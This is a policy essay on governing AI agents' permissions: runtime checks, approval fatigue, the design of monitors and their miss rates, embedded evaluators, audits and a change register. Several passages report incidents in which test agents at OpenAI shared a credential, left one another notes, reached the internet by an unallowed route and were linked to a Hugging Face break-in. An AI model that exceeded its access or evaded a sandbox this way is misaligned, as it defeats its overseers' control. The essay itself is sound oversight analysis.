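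One objection is that a reactor has a documented design, a list of accidents that engineers have studied for decades, and expert staff on site, while the shop has a short risk assessment and an engineer with a reason to finish quickly. Ruling out "an accident of a different type than any previously evaluated" is a strict test even when the list of evaluated accidents is long and careful, and almost every useful change would fail it if the list had only two entries.

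Kwon and Casper's hypothetical internal system changes every day, and a reactor-style evaluation of every change would be unworkable. If a company makes 30 changes a day and each evaluation takes two hours, it needs 60 hours of work a day. But change control can treat changes differently. If every change gets a five-minute first look and only one in twenty needs the full two hours, the total falls to five and a half hours a day. That is still a lot of work for a small company, and it depends on the first look catching the changes that need a full evaluation.

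Trading firms show that fast-changing software and change control can coexist, but their problem is narrower than overseeing AI agents. A firm can put a number on a trading order's price, quantity and venue. An agent with a browser can send an email, delete a file or open an account, and no single set of limits covers all of these. The trading rules therefore carry over well to refunds and database edits, but much less well to an agent that can use a whole computer. They don't guarantee good practice in trading either. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls on orders and found them "not always robust".

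The nuclear comparison is more convincing for developers of the most capable models than for the shop. These developers employ safety specialists, the potential harms are catastrophic, and the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice already resembles a safety analysis report. The AI Office could split the Code's "materially undermined" test into questions like those in 50.59, such as whether a new tool enables a kind of harm that the report did not consider. Developers could answer most of these questions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They could also send the AI Office a quarterly list of the changes they had judged immaterial, as exchanges already do for material changes, so that it could spot patterns that are not visible in any single change.

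The easiest practice for ordinary deployers to adopt is the trading firm's record of who made and who approved each change, because it doesn't require measuring risk. But neither a record nor a screen works well for changes that nobody proposes, such as gradual drift in an agent with memory. ESMA's advice comes closest to dealing with drift, because it directs attention to the accumulated change in a model's output. A deployer could follow it by regularly comparing the agent with its assessed baseline, as Nannini and colleagues propose.

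## Can permissions be checked while an AI agent is acting?

Change control depends on somebody noticing that a change needs review, and at the online shop nobody noticed the administrator credential. A company can also check each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect, so that it doesn't rely only on approving the system in advance. A manager who had never heard of the credential could still set a rule against refunds above £40, and software could apply it whenever the assistant tried to pay one.

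### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the assistant tries to issue a £35 refund. With a runtime check, the request passes through separate software before it reaches the payment system.

1. The assistant proposes the refund in a fixed format that gives the action, the order, the amount and the reason.
2. The checking software identifies which agent is asking and on whose behalf.
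3. It compares the request with the shop's written policy, which might permit one refund per order, up to £40, if there is a complaint on file.
4. It allows the refund, refuses it or refers it to an employee.
5. It records the request, the answer, the reason and the version of the policy it used.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system built this way. The final decision doesn't use a language model, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. If several rules match a request, a refusal overrides a referral, and a referral overrides permission. The policy can also require a particular kind of evidence, such as an approved change ticket, which no number of other documents can replace.

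Any action that no rule covers goes to a person. This would have helped the shop, because there was no reason for its policy to mention price changes. The first time the assistant tried to change a price with the administrator credential, an employee would have received the request and might have asked how the assistant got that power.

### Three permitted steps

Ordinary access control asks whether an agent may perform a certain type of action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that this is not enough for agents, because many violations come from a sequence of actions that are each acceptable. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

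π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and tools.
- P is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed in the current task.
- s is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ holds relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which confidential data.

The policy check returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes such an email less likely, but doesn't block it if the agent tries to send it.

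Suppose the shop's assistant may read parcel records, open fraud files and send emails to outside addresses. The shop rates its data for sensitivity from 0 to 10 and adopts one of the paper's policies for scoring outgoing messages. Each message's score is the highest sensitivity rating of any data the assistant has read during the task, divided by 10. The shop decides to allow actions that score below 0.3, refer those from 0.3 to 0.7, and refuse anything higher.

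| Step | Proposed action | Access control | Score | Result with the path policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a parcel's tracking record (sensitivity 1) | Permitted | 0 | Allowed |
| 2 | Open the customer's fraud file (sensitivity 8) | Permitted | 0 | Allowed |
| 3 | Email the courier company | Permitted | 0.8 | Refused |

If the assistant had emailed the courier before it opened the fraud file, the email would have scored only 0.1 and gone through. The two cases involve the same actions in a different order, so a check that considers each action separately cannot distinguish them.

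The policy is crude, though, because it depends only on what the assistant has read, not on what the email contains, so it would block a harmless request to collect a parcel. A filter that scanned the email's text would let that request through but could miss confidential information that the assistant had paraphrased, so the shop would probably want both the policy and the filter.

The fourth input matters when agents work together. In one of the paper's examples, a financial firm must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both agents would find the breach.

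### A budget for violations

Most organisations would have many policies. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If a second policy gave the email to the courier a score of 0.1 because the task was running long, the combined score would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. The formula treats the policies as independent, so low scores can add up in a long rulebook. Ten policies that each give an action a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40, enough for the shop to refer the action to a person even though no single policy's score would be.

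The organisation then chooses a budget, B, which is the expected number of violating tasks it will tolerate at any moment. It aims to get as much useful work as possible from its agents without exceeding B. Refusing everything would satisfy any budget but get no work done.

A budget of this kind takes into account how many copies of the assistant are running, which very few of the rules in earlier sections do. Suppose every task carries a 0.1% chance of a violation and the shop sets B at 0.1. With 20 copies working on one task each, the expected number of violations is 0.02, well within the budget. With 200 copies it is 0.2, twice the limit, although the assistant hasn't changed.

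The budget misses some risk because it counts only the score of each task's last step. If the shop allows an email that scores 0.2 and the assistant then finishes by closing the ticket, which scores 0, the total omits the email's risk. Counting the highest score in each task would be one way to fix this.

A bigger problem is that the scores can't yet be checked. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions turn out to be violations, but nobody has enough labelled records of agents at work to test this. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, sells a system based on these ideas and treats its scores as ratings of severity. The paper reports no experiments. For now, its argument about sequences is much more useful than its budget, because a rule such as "no outside email after opening a fraud file" doesn't need probabilities.

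### Why check before the action?

A company can apply the same policies to its logs afterwards, but then it can only detect violations. A review of the shop's logs on the morning after the 2,400 wrong refunds would have found the fault, but only after the shop had lost £96,000. Suppose instead that the shop checked each payment before it was made and referred every refund after the fiftieth in a night to an employee. If the employee spotted the pattern, the loss would stop at £2,000.

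Without a rule about the total, a runtime check would have approved all 2,400, because each refund was within the £40 limit.

Kaptein and colleagues note that outside suppliers of agents may provide logs of what an agent did but no way to intercept it. The shop bought its assistant from a vendor, so it could easily be in this position. Logs are better than checks made while the agent is acting for finding slow patterns, such as drift, in which no single step looks wrong.

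Checking in advance has drawbacks. If the checking software fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulations require the guarantee. The records also contain the sensitive data that the policy protects, so someone has to control who reads them. Delay is a smaller concern, since VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds per request in one test. A check covers only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that can run its own code may be able to get around it.

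### Introducing a check gradually

A company that switched on a full set of rules overnight would probably block a lot of legitimate work. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest four stages:

1. **Observe.** The software records proposed actions in a standard format and blocks nothing.
2. **Shadow.** It also works out what it would have decided, and reviewers look at where this differs from existing practice.
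3. **Selective enforcement.** The company enforces clear permissions and refusals for actions it understands well, and people review the ambiguous ones.
4. **Broad enforcement.** The company extends the rules once it knows which decisions will change, how much review they will create and how to handle incidents.

In the shadow stage, the shop might discover that customers who complain by phone never get a complaint on file, so its new rule would have refused all their refunds.

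Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases. It gave the expected answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have referred or refused. Conventional role-based access control wrongly allowed about half of the cases. But the expected answers follow the same logic that VeriWeave enforces, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed. It also shows that the evidence requirements are among the most important parts, because without them the system wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases.

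A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people, judging independently, would have allowed 80 of the actions, referred 20 and refused 50. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it referred 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, referred only one of those 80. Like VeriWeave, it allowed nothing it shouldn't have, although it referred three actions that it should have refused.

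The two judges agreed on every scenario, which suggests the scenarios were clearer than real cases tend to be. Neither test involved agents doing real work in a company. The 30 unnecessary referrals are still a useful warning, because in a company each one would take up employees' time.

### Giving each agent its own identity

A runtime check has to know who is asking. With the shop's shared credential, it might apply the operations team's rules to the assistant.

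The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on this problem during 2026. Like IMDA, *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST staff, recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it. It advises against permanent keys because people often leave keys in settings files and logs, and anyone who obtains one can use it. Short-lived credentials with a narrow purpose are safer. The shop could issue one that lasts ten minutes and permits a single refund of up to £40, so a thief could take £40 at most.

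This is an application of least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access it needs for its task. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, whose needs a programmer knows in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask whether access rules can update automatically when an agent gets new tools, and how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it from several sources. Records that are harmless alone might together reveal something the user has no right to know.

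NIST published these as questions for public comment, not as requirements. The project would initially cover only agents inside organisations, not those from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). It had released a summary of the responses, but not the practical guide it plans to write.

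An identity can also help reveal changes to the agent itself. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of each agent's definition, including its prompts and tools, when the company registers it. If the fingerprint no longer matches at the start of a task, the software blocks the agent until somebody registers the new version. Under this check, the shop's product manager would have had to register the assistant again after adding the refund tool. The check might have missed the administrator credential, because companies often store credentials separately from an agent's definition.

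### Do people read what they approve?

Asking a person to approve an action is only useful if the person considers it properly. The best data on this come from the approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

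Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share of dangerous commands that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

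The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. NIST's staff call the same danger "consent fatigue" and compare it to attacks that send login requests until a tired user accepts one.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

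Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model checks riskier actions before they run. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

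Auto mode compares less favourably on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

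According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it when it launched in March. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, though users who had chosen another default kept their setting. The evidence supports this change for people who were clicking through prompts or skipping them, but it is weaker for people who read each prompt carefully. Anthropic provided most of this evidence, although it paid outside firms to test the system against attacks.

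People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about quality rather than safety. Even so, approving a plan and a spending limit is more of a real decision than approving one more command after dozens of others.

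### How many reviewers would a company need?

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. Take 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported in September 2026, and assume that each makes ten requests an hour. If a person spends 30 seconds on each request, the work takes 2,500 hours for every hour the agents run:

30,000 × 10 × 30 seconds = 9,000,000 seconds = 2,500 hours

That means 2,500 people reviewing at once, with no breaks. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company needs 10,500 employees. The total depends mostly on how many requests reach a person.

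| Share of requests referred | Requests per hour | Reviewers at 30 seconds each | Reviewers at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 25 | 250 |

If a runtime check could settle 99% of requests, the company could spend five minutes reviewing each of the rest and still need only a tenth as many reviewers. In its second test, VeriWeave unnecessarily referred 20% of all scenarios. Ordinary work would contain far more routine requests than that test did, but the table shows how much the number of reviewers depends on the referral rate.

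Mohsenzadegan and colleagues advise companies to monitor unnecessary referrals, waiting times and reviewers' workload, because an overloaded team may start to approve requests mechanically or bypass the check. Reviewers also need to see the context of a request. An employee who sees only "email the courier" will probably approve it, so the request has to show that the assistant has just read a fraud file.

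### Who decides what the policy contains?

Someone has to write the policy that a runtime check enforces, and changing that policy is itself a deployment decision. If the shop's manager raises the refund limit from £40 to £400 before a sale, the software will apply the new limit as reliably as the old one. The engineer who attached the administrator credential could as easily have added a rule that allowed every action on older orders.

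A policy edit can also have a wider effect than a credential. In the system Kaptein and colleagues describe, a policy change applies to all agents immediately, so one mistaken line would affect all 200 copies of the assistant. When prompts annoy people, they write broad policies, as the standing rules in Claude Code show. Anthropic ignores those rules while auto mode is on, which is sensible, but it means the developer overrules a decision its users made.

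Mohsenzadegan and colleagues leave the content of the policy to accountable people, and their system does not determine whether a policy is legal. But they offer a good way to review changes. Before a new version takes effect, the company can run it on a fixed set of test cases and list every decision that would change. If the shop did the same with last month's requests, its manager might see that the higher limit would let 300 refunds through without review, which is much easier to judge than an edited number in a settings file. A second employee could approve the list, and the log would record which version of the policy applied to each refund.

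These measures work only if the company wants them to. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including monitoring and enforcement. He finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but concludes that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates. A company can write a lenient policy, follow it perfectly and keep a complete record of doing so, without any outsider seeing either the policy or the record.

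## Who outside the company could review routine decisions?

People outside a company can't judge its agents' permissions unless they know what those permissions are. As of late 2026, a few outside researchers have begun working inside the largest developers. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, and OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to justify their largest training runs in writing. Most of these measures focus on dangerous models, but some could also bring routine decisions, such as sharing a credential, to the attention of someone who had no part in them.

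### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" as well, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo tests models for deception and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument. The argument still applies to the credential that many of OpenAI's test jobs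 shared before the Hugging Face attack, because the credential was part of the test environment and an outsider who received only the finished model would never have seen it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

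This team could hear about a bad permission the same week somebody grants it. It is much less likely to hear about permissions that Anthropic's customers grant, since it can't see customer data. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. The table's last column is a judgement based on their published terms.

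| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits | Would it see a change of permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | Possibly, in records of internal use |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and separately its monitoring | The first phase covers a single run | Possibly, in that run's monitoring records |
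| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with selected models and documents | Only if a document mentions it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Unlikely |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilots are happening but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

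For routine decisions, the limits on evaluators' communication with employees matter most, because people usually learn about a shared password from a colleague or from a chat message complaining that something doesn't work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluator Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

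If an engineer tells Apollo that forty test jobs use the same credential, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it can also keep a fact known only from conversation out of the report.

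Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If that is true, a programme that relies on conversation can't work well.

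### Trade secrets

Developers have reason to restrict what evaluators publish. An evaluator could take one company's methods to a competitor, and a description of who can reach which server would help an attacker. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the precautions under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

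Outside reviewers often can't describe a risk without revealing something the company keeps secret. To address this, Anthropic gives METR deep access and can't veto what it publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI ask to remove a broader range of material, covering intellectual property "and other non-public information", which includes almost every permission inside a company.

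Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. These models can have the widest access. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator could receive the same unredacted version in confidence, which would protect the secrets while giving the facts to someone outside the company.

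Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners work for a public authority, so a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings can't choose a different examiner.

### Who pays, and who has the time?

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture seems partly at odds with this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded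 evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The nonprofits are in a better position. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. But Transluce still depends on OpenAI, which approves the Transluce staff who take part. The two organisations intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, and Transluce knows that this will need OpenAI's agreement. A government could reduce this dependence by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

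Time may be an even bigger constraint. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If a developer made 500 changes to tools and permissions a day and an evaluator needed five minutes to understand each one, reviewing them all would take about 42 hours a day. Six people working eight hours each have 48 hours, so they could do almost nothing else.

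Evaluators can hand some of the reading to AI, with mixed results. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

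### The White House accord and annual audits

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Each company chooses its auditor and agrees with it on what access it will have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its four pilots towards its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, the accord commits companies to much less than Altman asked for, and a company could probably comply without showing an auditor which credentials its agents hold.

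Illinois law SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, but a yearly audit can miss a problem that lasts only weeks. At OpenAI, about forty days passed between the first signs that agents were misusing the software server and the removal of the shared credential. An auditor who checked the settings on one random day that year would have had only about an 11% chance (40 ÷ 365) of checking during that period.

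An auditor who also read the year's records would be much more likely to find the credential, though this might happen months after it was removed. The company would still learn that nobody had questioned it. So the value of an annual audit for routine decisions depends on whether the company has to keep a record of them.

Two California bills address who could audit AI. AB 1405 would create a state registry of AI auditors, which would make it easier to exclude unqualified or compromised ones but would not by itself require anyone to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

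Certification would give a company a strong reason to invite a reviewer in, and the company would presumably pay for the review. It would also give the certifier a lot of power, and a certifier's mistakes could leave an injured person without compensation. Certifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The terms of a certificate would also have to cover changes to the system. If an assistant was certified when it could only read orders, its developer shouldn't keep the legal protection after somebody lets the assistant edit them.

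Congress could still override the states. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic sent to several congressional offices, partly because it would have replaced state rules with a federal standard he considers too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company would revise the draft to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators.

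### Could a safety case set limits on permissions?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce one before continuing a frontier training run. A reviewer would see the company's reasoning by then, instead of after an accident.

A safety case consists of claims that somebody can try to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building outside assessments around such claims, and the pilot at OpenAI works this way. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

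Both claims depend on deployment decisions. "No attempts so far" is weak evidence if the agents had no access worth abusing, and it says little about next month if they are about to get some. A good safety case would therefore state the conditions under which its evidence applies. For a cybersecurity test like OpenAI's, the limits might be:

- **Tools:** agents can run code and download software from one internal server.
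- **Permissions:** each job has its own credential, which can read from the server but not write to it.
- **Scale:** no more than 200 agents run at once.
- **Safeguards:** a monitor covers every session and can pause it.
- **Observed behaviour:** no agent has connected to anything outside the test.

Any breach would reopen the case, so an engineer who wanted to reuse a credential would only need to notice that the second line no longer held. The conditions in a Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice work similarly, but a developer can leave them much vaguer.

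The last line matters because OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet that no setting allowed. A case that listed only the official permissions would still have seemed valid.

To avoid delaying urgent security fixes, the rule could always let an engineer remove a tool, revoke a credential or reduce the number of agents immediately and explain it afterwards. Widening access would require the reviewer's agreement first. In an emergency, the company could grant wider access for, say, 72 hours, after which it would expire unless the reviewer agreed to extend it.

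Under that rule, OpenAI could have removed the shared credential on the night it discovered the break-in. The restart on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again, would have needed an updated case. A reviewer might have accepted that case because OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew about, but would have had good reason to ask how the company knew there were no others.

A company that sets its own limits can make them so loose that it never breaches them, for example by allowing 100,000 agents when it runs 1,000. OpenAI's proposal covers training runs, so it would not apply when a customer gives a finished model an administrator credential. A safety case can stop a decision only if someone outside the company must accept the case first. Transluce will be able to read OpenAI's safety-case documents, but its agreement does not let it reject them.

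### A register of changes

Kwon and Casper describe several ways to give regulators more visibility, without recommending any one of them. For systems that change constantly, companies could keep auditable records of modifications, test results and incidents for regulators to inspect periodically. Automated monitoring could supplement these inspections. More intensive oversight would cost companies more, and the regulator would need staff who understand the records.

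A change register would be a fairly simple form of such a record. The company would add an entry whenever somebody changed an agent's tools, permissions, scale or safeguards, and the regulator could read the entries at any time. Some of the fields can come from practices developers already recommend. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says a report on an outside assessment should disclose the system tested, its tool access and harness, the resources available and the checks on the results. This advice is about evaluations, but a reader would need much the same information to understand a deployment.

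The right-hand column below shows an entry for OpenAI's shared credential, reconstructed from the company's account of the incident. Square brackets mark details that the company would have had to fill in.

| Field | Entry for the shared credential |
|---|---|
| Date and system | [Date], training and testing jobs, with [model versions] |
| What changed | Jobs use a common credential for the internal software server |
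| Reason | Agents need to download software |
| What it can reach | The server, and [anything the server can reach] |
| Who else uses it | Many separate jobs |
| Scale | [Number of jobs and simultaneous agents] |
| Safeguards switched off | Production safeguards, in the hacking tests |
| Assessment it relies on | [The test or safety case that covers this set-up] |
| Requested and approved by | [Two different people] |
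| Expiry, and how to undo it | [Date, and which jobs would stop] |
| Later problems | About 26 May: agents leave one another notes and some reach the internet |

A reader could have seen from this that supposedly separate jobs shared a way in, so trouble in one could spread to the others. The field on what the credential can reach would have prompted someone to check whether the server was connected to the internet. The entry would not have revealed the flaw in the server's software, which nobody at OpenAI knew about when they set up the jobs.

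The last field might have been the most useful. If the on-call staff had opened the register before giving their advice on 27 June, they would have learned that another team had seen the same behaviour a month earlier. A regulator reading it that day would have seen that the problem was known, that the credential was still in use, and that nobody was named as having decided to keep it.

### Which systems belong in it, and who would read it?

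Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of rule for deciding which systems come under oversight. A functional rule is based on what a system does, and might cover any system that performs work the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical rule is based on a measurement, such as the total computing power a system has used in operation. Mechanical rules are easier for regulators to check and harder for companies to evade. But an agent can gain control of a production server without using much computing power, so a functional rule suits permissions better, although it depends on the company describing its systems honestly.

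Another proposal is to start a review when a system passes a certain capability test, enters a new high-stakes use or shows a pattern of worrying incidents. Companies might train their models to stay below the thresholds, and somebody would have to keep the thresholds up to date. Entries in a register would show new uses and incidents, but the capability tests would still be needed.

The developer in the earlier example would produce 500 entries a day, or more than 180,000 a year, but nobody needs to read them all. The regulator's software could flag entries that combine several warning signs, such as a credential that more than one agent uses, a route outside the company and a missing expiry date. If 2% of entries were flagged, a person could read the day's ten in under an hour. The software would miss some bad decisions, and a company could learn which words to avoid so that its entries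 aren't flagged, so the regulator should also read a few entries chosen at random.

A company might also leave entries out of the register. An embedded evaluator could check for this by choosing twenty live credentials and looking for the matching entries, which takes a day and requires little expertise in AI. Ordinary IT auditors could do this work, so that the few specialists who can recognise a deceptive model have more time to look for one.

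A list of every developer's credentials would be valuable to spies, so it should probably stay on the company's premises, contain no passwords, and be open to only a few inspectors. The company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the file each night, which would expose later edits without revealing the contents.

Kwon and Casper suggest that existing confidential reports could be expanded in the same way. For instance, California's regular summaries of risk from internal use could include the underlying test data and methods, and the state could have set steps to follow when a company reports high risk. This would require secure facilities and expert staff, which regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have managed to put in place with money and time.

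All of this would be disproportionate for the online shop, and no regulator could read the registers of a million small businesses. The shop could instead keep the same fields in a spreadsheet and show it to its payment company or insurer if something went wrong.

### Who could refuse a change?

So far, the embedded evaluators can report on a company and complain to its leaders, but they can't stop anything under their published terms. Apollo warns in its principles that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

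According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft federal bill was meant to let the US Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. This would separate the people who find a problem from the people who decide what to do about it. But a court case is far too slow and cumbersome for a decision about a credential, and a company could make the dangerous change long after the court's review of the model had ended.

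Kwon and Casper list other consequences: fines that rise with a company's revenue, a ban on new releases until the company's internal use complies with the rules, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. All of these require somebody to detect the breach, which is why Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protection essential. A register would also help, because a false entry is much easier to prove than a bad judgement. Courts can act without any new law, though a lawsuit comes months after the decisions it concerns. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its Attorney General described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

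A single outside body with the power to refuse every change could hold back one company while a competitor went ahead, and its staff would know every developer's secrets. METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both. This is understandable because few organisations have its experience, but anything METR tends to overlook may go unnoticed at both companies.

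A narrower power would be safer and probably more useful. A regulator could freeze a single widening of access for two or three days by giving written reasons. The freeze would then lapse unless a court or a senior official extended it. The developer could appeal, and could still tighten access during the freeze. At OpenAI, a three-day freeze from 7 July would have lasted until 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Whether it would have prevented anything depends on what the company did during the freeze.
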